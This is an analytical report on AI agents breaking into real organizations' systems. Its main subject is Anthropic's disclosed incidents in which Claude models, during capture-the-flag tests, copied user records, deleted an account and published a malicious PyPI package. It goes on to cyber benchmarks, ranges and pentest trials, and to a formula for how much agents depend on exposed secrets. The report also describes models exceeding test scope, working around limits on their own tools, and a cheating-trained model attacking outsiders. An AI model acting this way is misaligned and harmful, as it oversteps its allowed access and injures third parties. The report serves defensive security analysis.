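OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to search its own tests for anything similar. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organization's systems. Four of these runs involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, a single run from January that it had missed in its first review.

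Some of these models were among the most capable Anthropic had, but they broke in through weak passwords, services that required no login, and other well-known weaknesses. Anthropic says none of the models in the July incidents found or exploited a complex vulnerability.

### How the models reached the internet

All seven runs were capture-the-flag challenges, a standard exercise in which the contestant has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information (the flag). Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models, built the fictional scenarios. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. They were not told which systems were off limits. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the safeguards that their developer adds to its products.

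The models therefore also got out through a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that they did not need to hack their way out. But at least one model, Claude Mythos 5, did need a secret, and reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. Anthropic also checked its recent internal tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It found no case of a model breaking through the test environment's boundary to reach outside systems.

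The first review missed the January run because the AI agent searching the transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to security. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, so there are probably few such incidents left to find.

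### Four ways in

| Model | Way in | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | A machine it could reach, then a password in a file | Took more credentials, changed settings, read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Basic weaknesses in a company's web application | Copied user records and credentials, deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran | Entered a security company's live database |
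| Internal research model | Credentials on an exposed debug page and a common web flaw | Downloaded files, installed a remote-control script |

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it spent about 1,800 actions attacking the exercise's target without success. It then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. About 25 actions later, it was downloading the email addresses of all the company's users, 433 by its count. It went on to read their data, find secrets there and delete an account before it lost access.

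The real company was evidently much easier to break into than the simulated one. The exercise may have been unusually hard, and the model saw signs that others, probably also AI agents, had already been inside the real system. Even so, a model that fails a test can still break into a company whose defenses are weaker than the test's. Anthropic doesn't specify which weaknesses let Opus 4.7 in, but it gives weak passwords and systems that required no login as examples for the July incidents in general.

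The research model's case involved both a bad setting and a software flaw. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so it began scanning nearby network addresses for the flag. It mistook the machines it found for other contestants' targets. One company had left credentials on a publicly accessible debug page, which shows developers the inner workings of a program. The model also used SQL injection, which works when a program mistakenly passes a visitor's text to its database as a command.

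Anthropic doesn't say whether the model needed both, so removing the debug page might not have kept the model out. Like the flaws ARTEX exploits in companies' own portals, this one was of a familiar kind, though it may have been previously unknown.

In the exercise, Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It published a malicious package under that name, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them. One of these companies, which Mythos 5 had not chosen as a target, exposed its credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's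 database.

The scanner was supposed to run unknown packages, but it was a mistake to leave working credentials where those packages could read them. Hugging Face made a similar mistake when its workers opened strangers' files while holding production credentials. All 15 systems ran the malicious code, but Anthropic reports a leak from only one. Security companies probably isolate such systems better than most, so this rate isn't typical, but it shows that an owner can let hostile code run without giving it anything to steal.

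After settling on the plan, Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions to publish the package. Most of this effort went into opening an account, which required an email address. Many email providers wanted a phone number, and the model even tried to find money to pay for one. OpenAI's agents avoided this kind of obstacle at Hugging Face by using other people's leaked tokens. Mythos 5's success makes it more plausible that OpenAI's agents could have managed without the tokens, though perhaps only after a long delay. The comparison is rough because the two sites have different sign-up rules, but leaked secrets can clearly save an agent a lot of work even when it could succeed without them.

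The early version of Opus 4.6 was the most reluctant of the four. It accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's, and then tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's testing software kept the run going, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It eventually got into an outside machine, though Anthropic doesn't explain how. A file there contained a password that gave it administrator rights.

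In at least three of the four incidents, the model got further by using credentials that an owner had left within its reach. Few of these were public the way a key on GitHub is. The model could get the scanner's credentials and the password file only after its code was running on the machine or it had logged in. Searching public code for leaked keys would probably not have found either, but narrower permissions and better storage would have helped.

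The victims' monitoring did little to stop these intrusions. By July 30, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organizations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The simple methods don't show the limits of what these models could do, since an agent will usually take the easiest way in. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic tested it on benchmarks that measure the ability to find new flaws. The incidents show that little skill was needed to get into these particular systems.

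### One company in 9,000

The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company. This is one of the few cases with public figures for both targets and victims.

Suppose each target had the same small chance *p* of being broken into, independently of the others. The number of break-ins would then roughly follow a Poisson distribution (used for counts of rare events) with mean λ = 9,000*p*. One break-in among the 9,000 targets puts the estimate of *p* at 1/9,000, or about 0.01%.

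A single event leaves a lot of uncertainty. The lower end of the 95% interval is the mean at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more break-ins, and the upper end is the mean at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none:

- 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 0.025
- e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing by 9,000 gives a range from about one target in 355,000 (0.0003%) to one in 1,600 (0.06%), a more than 200-fold difference.

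This wide interval accounts only for chance, and two bigger problems make 0.01% a poor estimate of the model's success rate. The targets weren't a random sample of companies, because the model scanned the addresses around its original target. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of those addresses had a working system behind them, and the calculation counts empty addresses as failures even though there was nothing there to break into.

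Scanning a system is also very different from attacking it. Anthropic first wrote that the model had penetrated several neighboring systems, then corrected this on September 10 to say that it had tried to penetrate several and entered one. If "several" meant five, the success rate per attempt would be 20%, about 1,800 times the rate per scanned target. The 95% interval for one success in five attempts runs from about 0.5% to 72%, so the 20% figure would also be nearly useless.

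The model also ended its attack early, after it recognized the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In the other replays it continued, and with more time it might have entered other systems.

However, selection biases the estimate upward, because Anthropic reported this run for ending in a break-in. Any runs that scanned thousands of addresses without getting into a system would not appear among the incidents, and counting them would lower the rate.

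The run is better evidence of how little effort it takes to look for a weak target. According to Anthropic's timeline, scanning the surrounding addresses took at most 28 of the run's roughly 1,330 actions, while breaking in and exploring what lay behind took hundreds. At a rate of 0.01%, scanning another 100,000 similar addresses would turn up about eleven companies, though the interval runs from zero to about 60.

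### Later cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case on August 4. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag challenge, as it usually did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

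The institute's rate of nine in 43, about 21%, isn't directly comparable with the six in 141,006 from Anthropic's first review. The institute counted all unsanctioned actions, while Anthropic counted break-ins, and many of the runs in Anthropic's review may never have touched the internet. Neither figure measures how often the model succeeds when it attacks a company. The case may also have involved exploiting people's trust, which a system's owner can't fix by revoking keys or correcting settings. Anthropic later built a simulation based partly on the case, and one of the behaviors it tested for was deceiving code reviewers.

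Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder behavior, some of it on websites run by US government agencies. It sorts the cases into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
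- using link shorteners to get around limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Only the first group clearly involves a software flaw, which Anthropic again calls basic. The third involves a restriction that failed. Submitting a form requires no weakness, and Claude used the link shorteners to get around a limit on itself rather than anyone else's defenses. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal impact. It withheld the organizations' names partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

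### Ability and willingness

Much of Anthropic's September assessment is about why the models attacked real systems, which concerns their propensity rather than their capability. In July, the company said they did so because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models were reckless and biased toward explanations that let them continue.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made the exploits easy so that skill would not matter. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 could presumably have carried out the same steps.

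A model that rarely attacks outsiders on its own initiative may therefore still be highly capable of attacking them when a criminal directs it and the safeguards fail. A less capable model can also take harmful actions more often. In another simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the more capable model.

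### Compared with the Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic said in July that OpenAI's agents had needed an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, while the Claude models used a path that was already open. The Claude models also worked alone, for between 10 and 34 hours per run, whereas OpenAI's agents shared secrets and discoveries with one another. The Decoder cites a WIRED report in which several security experts attribute the Hugging Face case, too, to human error in basic security practice. That fairly describes how both companies set up their tests, but it doesn't mean the two sets of break-ins were equally easy.

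Anthropic had some reason to stress how basic the techniques were, because that supported its initial view that the incidents were mainly operational failures. In September it partly withdrew that view but left its description of the weaknesses unchanged. It has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check that case, but the other victims' weaknesses are known only from Anthropic's summaries. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

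The agents' goals may explain more of the difference between the Claude and OpenAI cases than their skill does. Nothing in these cases suggests that the Claude models were much less skilled than OpenAI's, and nobody has published a test of both on the same systems. OpenAI's agents needed particular data held by one company, so they had to use new flaws to get past whatever defenses that company had. The research model would try any nearby machine that might hold its flag, and the early Opus 4.6 also settled for a machine it happened to find. Opus 4.7 did target one company, but that company was poorly defended. An agent that can choose among thousands of systems needs to find only one that is badly protected, so it can succeed with less skill than an agent that has to get into a particular system.

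## Agent performance in tests with controlled environments

Test designers can control how many leaked secrets and misconfigured systems an agent finds, whereas in a real break-in that depends on the victim's mistakes. They can give the agent only a software flaw, build an imitation network full of bad settings, or get an owner's permission to attack a live network.

### Exploiting known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. It has 898 tasks, each based on a real, known flaw: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use the flaw to run unauthorized code, and prove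 this by retrieving a hidden flag. An AI judge reads the transcript and rejects solutions that relied on a different flaw.

These tests are designed to give the agent no help from leaked secrets, so a high score reflects skill. But it reflects only part of the skill an intrusion takes, because the agent doesn't have to choose a target, discover the flaw or find its way around a company's network.

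With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 managed 54, and the other four models 15 or fewer. Scores had risen a good deal by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's new model, gives these:

| Model | Share of ExploitGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% |
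| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks and gave its own models no time limit, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, Astra alone solved a much larger share of tasks than all the models Wang and colleagues tested, which together solved 239 tasks, or 27%, even though two of them had six hours per task.

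The strict scoring understates what an attacker could do, because it rejects successful attacks that used a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview retrieved the flag in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but the judge rejected 69 and 90 of these, respectively, for that reason. Some agents decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for new ones. Others may have remembered published flaws in the same old software, in which case missing patches also helped them.

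In any test built on known flaws, the model may remember the flaws it is asked to exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 older flaws in V8. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled another published flaw and used that.

OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer of the test's limits. Astra's memory of the older flaws probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the older test gives credit for partial progress and pools five attempts, while the newer one counts only complete attacks. Some of the newer flaws may also be impossible to exploit fully. Even so, the lower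 score is the better guide to what Astra could do against systems whose owners are a few weeks late in installing a patch.

The testers ran these models without the safeguards in the public products. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit. Cheaper models were much worse at these tasks in the spring, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 solved only four. Criminals using ARTEX succeeded with inexpensive Chinese models, which suggests that their targets could be exploited with much easier techniques than ExploitGym requires.

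### Unknown flaws in widely used software

Agents can also find previously unknown flaws. An earlier benchmark, *CyberGym*, led to the discovery of 34, although the best agents then solved only about 20% of its main tasks. Models from Anthropic's Mythos family have since helped uncover 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, some up to 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). Kovacs reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's newest model was better still at finding vulnerabilities (*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

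Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Working attacks are therefore better evidence of an agent's reach than counts of the flaws it finds.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and asked it to break into each. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It needed less than 12 hours to gain higher privileges on the operating system. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws. In another OpenAI test of 22 challenges, almost all involving unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

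Irregular, which also helps Anthropic test its models, ran a broader trial for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It set 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Some challenges could be solved with a known flaw in a realistic configuration, so not all of the solutions involved unknown flaws.

Irregular sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be:

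| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Human expectations of difficulty evidently do not reliably predict which systems an agent can break into, at least below the top level.

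Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, but OpenAI says Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system, which it hasn't named. The two companies may have set different standards. Irregular's browser challenge, for example, had one of the browser's main protections switched off. OpenAI also let Astra use up to 64 subagents and work for more than a day. Both companies use "hardened" for software that is difficult to exploit, but a company can run such software and still have a factory password on its backup server.

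Owners who limit exposure get some protection even from unknown flaws. One flaw that Astra discovered lets an attacker take over a common database program, but only if the attacker can reach the server over a network. The operating-system attack works only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. A flaw that Astra found in a mobile device requires an installed app with permission to read text messages. Finding these flaws took skill and did not depend on exposure, but the number of systems an attacker can break into with them depends partly on what owners have left reachable.

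The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about this kind of skill. Epoch AI notes that some skeptics doubt the importance of Mythos because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and caused no disaster after its launch. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had the filters that stopped it on ExploitGym.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a closed imitation network in which the agent has to complete a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a 32-step range that imitates a corporate network and a seven-step range that imitates an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing a model could use improved its performance by about the same amount. AISI saw no plateau, so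 a model's score depends partly on how much computing the tester allows.

Later models have finished both ranges. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in the corporate attack and completed all of them in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's ranges. By mid-May, a Mythos model had reportedly completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and become the first to finish the industrial one. These mid-May results come from a secondhand summary, Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, and with only ten attempts in each test, the rise from three to six could be luck.

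Success in a long attack is very sensitive to reliability at each step. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, that each succeeds with the same probability *p*, and that one failure ends the attempt. Finishing 30% of attempts then requires *p*^32 = 0.3, so *p* is about 96.3%, while finishing 60% requires about 98.4%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this model is rough, but it shows how a small gain in skill could double the completion rate. It also shows that a system's owner can stop the whole attack by making one step impossible, unless the agent has another route.

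*Section 3*, an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, says the private ranges that outside testers used contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. A single score doesn't show how much the agent relied on each type of weakness.

A cyber range normally has to contain a route to the goal, or no agent could finish it. A completion rate of six in ten is therefore the agent's chance of success when a route is guaranteed to exist. Only measurements of real networks can show how often real companies have such a route.

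Agents were similarly capable but inconsistent on other ranges. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded at least once in nine scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open collection of ranges, found in June that agents could already gain a foothold in a network and move further into it, but could not yet reliably complete an attack from start to finish.

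Range scores are harder to apply to networks with active defenders. AISI stressed that it tested Mythos Preview under controlled conditions and gave it explicit instructions and access. In the evasion group of Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. Astra succeeded every time in the groups on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. Evasion is the one area of these tests where Astra, the newer model, barely improved on Sol, so agents may do noticeably worse against an active security team than range scores suggest.

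### Trials on real networks

A trial on a live network avoids the problem of planted weaknesses, because the weaknesses are those the owner left there. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents and ten paid professionals on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave each professional a student-level account and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They ran their own system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours and scored the first ten.

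One version of ARTEMIS used a mix of models and came second overall, with nine valid findings. The other used only GPT-5, cost about $18 an hour, and came seventh, with six valid findings. Existing agents did worse. Three of them found nothing, two of those because they refused the task.

The study lists all its findings, so they can be sorted by kind. The sorting below is rough because it relies only on their titles, and it counts a weakness once for each participant who reported it.

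| Kind of weakness | ARTEMIS, both versions | Ten professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed secrets, default passwords, missing login checks and other bad settings | 13 | 44 |
| Software flaws, including outdated programs | 1 | 22 |
| Could be either | 1 | 3 |
| Total valid findings | 15 | 69 |

Nearly everything ARTEMIS found was exposure, such as default passwords on devices that control servers, and shared folders and a staff directory that anyone on the network could read. About a third of the professionals' findings (22) were software flaws, though one person found nine of them. The scoring rewarded technically difficult findings, so it did not encourage ARTEMIS to stick to easy ones.

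This university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules on patching, which may be why so many of the remaining weaknesses were misconfigurations. Even so, every professional found at least one critical weakness.

ARTEMIS also missed some serious exposure. Eight of the ten professionals found they could control Windows machines through a remote-access device that required no password. ARTEMIS found the device but had trouble with its graphical interface, so it reported two minor faults and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS used a factory password to get into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open its login page. These results had little to do with the ability to exploit flaws, and they show that an agent's tools can determine which exposed systems it can use.

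The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about two bad settings and two software flaws it had missed. It found each of the four in at least one run. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognizing where to try them. A better model might therefore have found more of both kinds of weakness.

These results are now old because the models date from 2025, and the difference between the two versions shows how much the choice of model mattered. The university's staff also knew about the trial and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so some of the agents' successes might have failed in a real attack.

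A more recent trial shows that a misconfiguration can take considerable skill to exploit. UK AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data, at a computing cost of less than £150. The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This counts as exposure under the definitions used here because the owner could remove it by changing settings, although the owner would first have to know about it, and finding it took a capable model.

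### Tests that remove a weakness

Two tests come close to comparing what the same agent can do with and without exposure, though both concern software flaws rather than secrets.

Wang and colleagues first ran ExploitGym with several standard protections switched off. These protections make a flaw harder to exploit without fixing it, for instance by placing a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. The researchers then turned the protections on and reran the tasks that each model had solved.

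| Model | Solved without the protections | Still solved with them | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models combined | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The protections stopped most attacks by every model, but the stronger models still succeeded on a larger share of the tasks they had solved without them. Testing a defense against a weaker agent can therefore overstate how well it works against a stronger one. The shares may be slightly too low, since the agents retried each task only once and could have failed by chance. Nobody has published this comparison for Astra, which solves far more of the tasks.

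The other test, summarized in *Section 3*, comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had models attack a version of Firefox, then removed the two most useful flaws and repeated the test. Mythos Preview still at least partially succeeded in 85.2% of attempts, but it gained the ability to run arbitrary code in only 4.4%. Although it had been able to use four flaws to do this, it evidently depended heavily on two of them.

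Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better after the two best flaws were removed. The suggested explanation is that it could recognize these flaws but not exploit them, and explored more widely without them. If that is right, removing a weakness not only prevents the attacks that used it but also changes how the agent spends its time. The same could apply to leaked secrets. An agent that loses a working key may find another route, and one that no longer wastes hours on a useless key may get further than before.

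None of these tests ran the same agent on the same network with the network's secrets in place and then with them revoked. Comparing scores across tests doesn't show the effect of exposure either, because the tasks differ, as with Astra's 42% on ExploitGym and 59% on CyScenarioBench. *Pentest Tests* (2026) isolates exposure by giving each agent 15 minutes to exploit one specific misconfiguration in a group of servers, but it doesn't measure what the agent could do without that misconfiguration.

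Before Lin and colleagues published, the university fixed every weakness they had identified. They don't report running ARTEMIS again on the repaired network, which would have provided the missing comparison by showing how much it could still reach.

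## How much of an agent's reach comes from exposure

If the researchers had rerun ARTEMIS on the repaired university network, they could have calculated how much it depended on exposure. An agent's dependence, D, compares its success rates, S, before and after such repairs:

D = 1 − S(hardened) ÷ S(as found)

S(as found) is the share of targets the agent gets into when the owners have changed nothing. S(hardened) is the share of those targets it gets into, with the same time and money, after the owners harden them. If D is 0%, the agent gets into the same share of targets after hardening as before. If D is 100%, it no longer gets into any of them.

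D covers known flaws as well as exposure because hardening includes patching. A narrower version counts only leaked secrets and bad settings. The two can differ greatly, as in the React2Keys campaign, where the attacker entered through a known flaw. For entry in that campaign, D would be close to 100% and the narrower version close to zero.

The formula is undefined for an agent that never gets in, because the denominator is zero. D is negative when an agent does better after hardening, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Anthropic's Firefox test.

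### Two invented agents

Suppose a weak agent and a strong one attack the same group of companies, with these invented results:

| Agent | Success as found | Success after hardening | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Strong | 80% | 30% | 62.5% |

Hardening can prevent many break-ins even when D is low. The strong agent depends less on exposure than the weak agent does, but hardening prevents 50 of its break-ins per 100 companies, compared with 20 for the weak agent.

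Real agents show the same order in the closest available test, ExploitGym with and without its standard protections. D falls from 100% for the weakest models to 71% for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures measure dependence on missing protections, not on leaked secrets, but they are the only published figures that allow the formula to be applied to several models.

D doesn't measure how much of the strong agent's success is due to exposure and how much to skill. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, divides a joint result among its causes by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes. The starting point here is the weak agent attacking hardened companies, where it succeeds 0% of the time. Adding exposure means returning the companies to the state their owners left them in, and adding skill means replacing the weak agent with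 the strong one.

| Order | Points from exposure | Points from skill |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure added first | 20 | 60 |
| Skill added first | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 35 | 45 |

Under the Shapley value, exposure accounts for 35 of the 80 points, or 44%, whereas D is 62.5%. The difference comes from break-ins that need both exposure and skill. Exposure alone gives 20 points and skill alone gives 30, so the other 30 appear only when the strong agent attacks the exposed companies. D includes all 30 because they disappear without exposure, while the Shapley value splits them evenly between exposure and skill.

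Dependence on skill can be calculated the same way, by replacing the strong agent with the weak one and leaving the companies unchanged. That gives 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The two dependences add up to 137.5% because both include the same 30 points. If a break-in needs both a key and someone able to use it, removing either one prevents it, so it counts toward both dependences.

The Shapley value also depends on what counts as having no skill. If the starting point is no attacker instead of a weak agent, exposure by itself produces nothing, and the split becomes 25 points for exposure and 55 for skill, even though the strong agent and the companies haven't changed. D is more useful for most purposes because it describes something an owner could do.

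Assigning a percentage of an agent's reach to exposure can be arbitrary, as a case at OpenAI two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion shows. OpenAI had given its test agents a shared login to the package server so that they could download software. On June 26, agents used that login and a previously unknown flaw to obtain an administrator's rights. The flaw was useful only to someone with an ordinary login, and that login gave no special rights without the flaw, so crediting each with half of the result would be arbitrary. The same reasoning applies to leaked secrets, although this login was not one.

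### How the attackers got in and got further

No real incident provides both success rates, but the incidents show where attackers used exposure. In the table below, an "inside secret" is a secret the attacker could find only after getting into a system. Weak passwords count as misconfigurations.

| Case | Entry | Spread | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls | Misconfiguration | Inside secrets | Inside secrets, misconfiguration |
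| Cloud store reached with secrets from GitHub | Leaked secret | Not reported | Probably the same leaked secret |
| Google's six-hour case | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| React2Keys | Known flaw | Not reported | Inside secrets |
| ARTEX intrusions | Leaked secrets, misconfigurations and flaws | Mostly not reported | Mostly not reported |
| Hugging Face | Unknown flaws, with leaked secrets used to publish the dataset | Inside secrets, misconfiguration | Inside secrets |
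| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unclear | Inside secret | Inside secret |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably misconfiguration | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Misconfiguration | Inside secret | Inside secret |
| Anthropic's research model | Leaked secret and a flaw, probably unknown | Unclear | Unclear |

The entry for Opus 4.7 is an inference. Weak passwords and services without a login are general examples from the July incidents. Anthropic mentions neither in its accounts of the Mythos 5 and research-model cases, so they probably come from the Opus 4.7 case.

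Attackers entered in many different ways. In four of the eight cases with a known way in, they needed only a leaked secret or a misconfiguration. The ARTEX intrusions and the research model's case involved a mixture, React2Keys involved a known flaw, and the Hugging Face intrusion involved unknown flaws. The attacks were much more alike after entry. Secrets were involved in all six cases where the record shows how the attackers got further or what they took, and in five of them the attackers found the secrets once inside.

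Even if the eight cases were a random sample, four out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 84% (the 95% interval). The cases weren't randomly sampled, and they aren't independent. Five of the ten rows come from tests at two AI companies, and one outside firm designed the exercises in four of those five. The ARTEX row combines an unknown number of intrusions. Only one row shows agents entering a company mainly through flaws they had discovered in complex production software.

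The share of attacks that depended on bad settings also varies with whether one counts campaigns or machines. Of the FortiGate and React2Keys campaigns, only FortiGate depended on bad settings, so the share is half by campaign. But FortiGate reached about 600 firewalls and React2Keys over 19,000 servers, so the share is only about 3% by machine.

### How intrusions usually begin

If human attackers also rely on leaked secrets and misconfigured systems, agents' dependence on them may not be unusual. Three large annual or half-yearly reports record how intrusions begin. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. *M-Trends 2026* covers investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* charts intrusions into Google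 Cloud customers' systems separately from Mandiant's cases across all the major cloud providers.

| Cases counted | Software flaws | Stolen or weak credentials | Misconfiguration | Deceiving people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, year to late 2025 | 31% | 13% | No separate figure | 22% |
| Mandiant, all investigations, 2025 | 32% | 9% | No separate figure | At least 17% |
| Google Cloud, its own customers, late 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% | 25.9% | No separate figure |
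| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cloud cases, late 2025 | 2% | 21% | 7% | 31% |

The share of intrusions that began with a software flaw ranges from 2% to 44.5%, and both figures come from the same publication. Much of the gap comes from differences in the victims. Google Cloud's own chart includes attacks by opportunists who install cryptocurrency miners on any customer's server they can enter, and customers have to patch the programs on those servers themselves. Mandiant's cloud cases also include online services such as Salesforce, which the provider patches. An outsider has fewer flaws to exploit on these services and more to gain from an employee's login.

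Reports differ just as much in how they categorize attacks. The chart of Mandiant's cloud cases attributes 83% of them to "identity", a category that includes phishing, compromised suppliers and malicious insiders. Stolen credentials account for only 21 of those 83 percentage points. In its annual figures, Mandiant counts something as an exploit only if the flaw has an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. A mistake in a company's own supplier portal, of the kind ARTEX finds, would normally have no entry and so wouldn't be counted as an exploit.

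Verizon's 13% is hard to compare even with its own earlier figures. Security Point Break (2026) notes that the credential abuse figure fell partly because Verizon moved some cases into a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story. Verizon's chart also leaves out breaches caused by an owner's error. That may well include cases where a company leaves a database open and strangers read it, so the chart probably misses some of the clearest cases of exposure.

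None of the three has a category for leaked secrets. Mandiant's "stolen credentials" include keys from public code, but also passwords that malicious software has copied from an employee's laptop, which an owner can't prevent by keeping secrets out of code. The "prior compromise" category, another 10%, covers access that one criminal group took over from another, and some of that access presumably began with a stolen password too.

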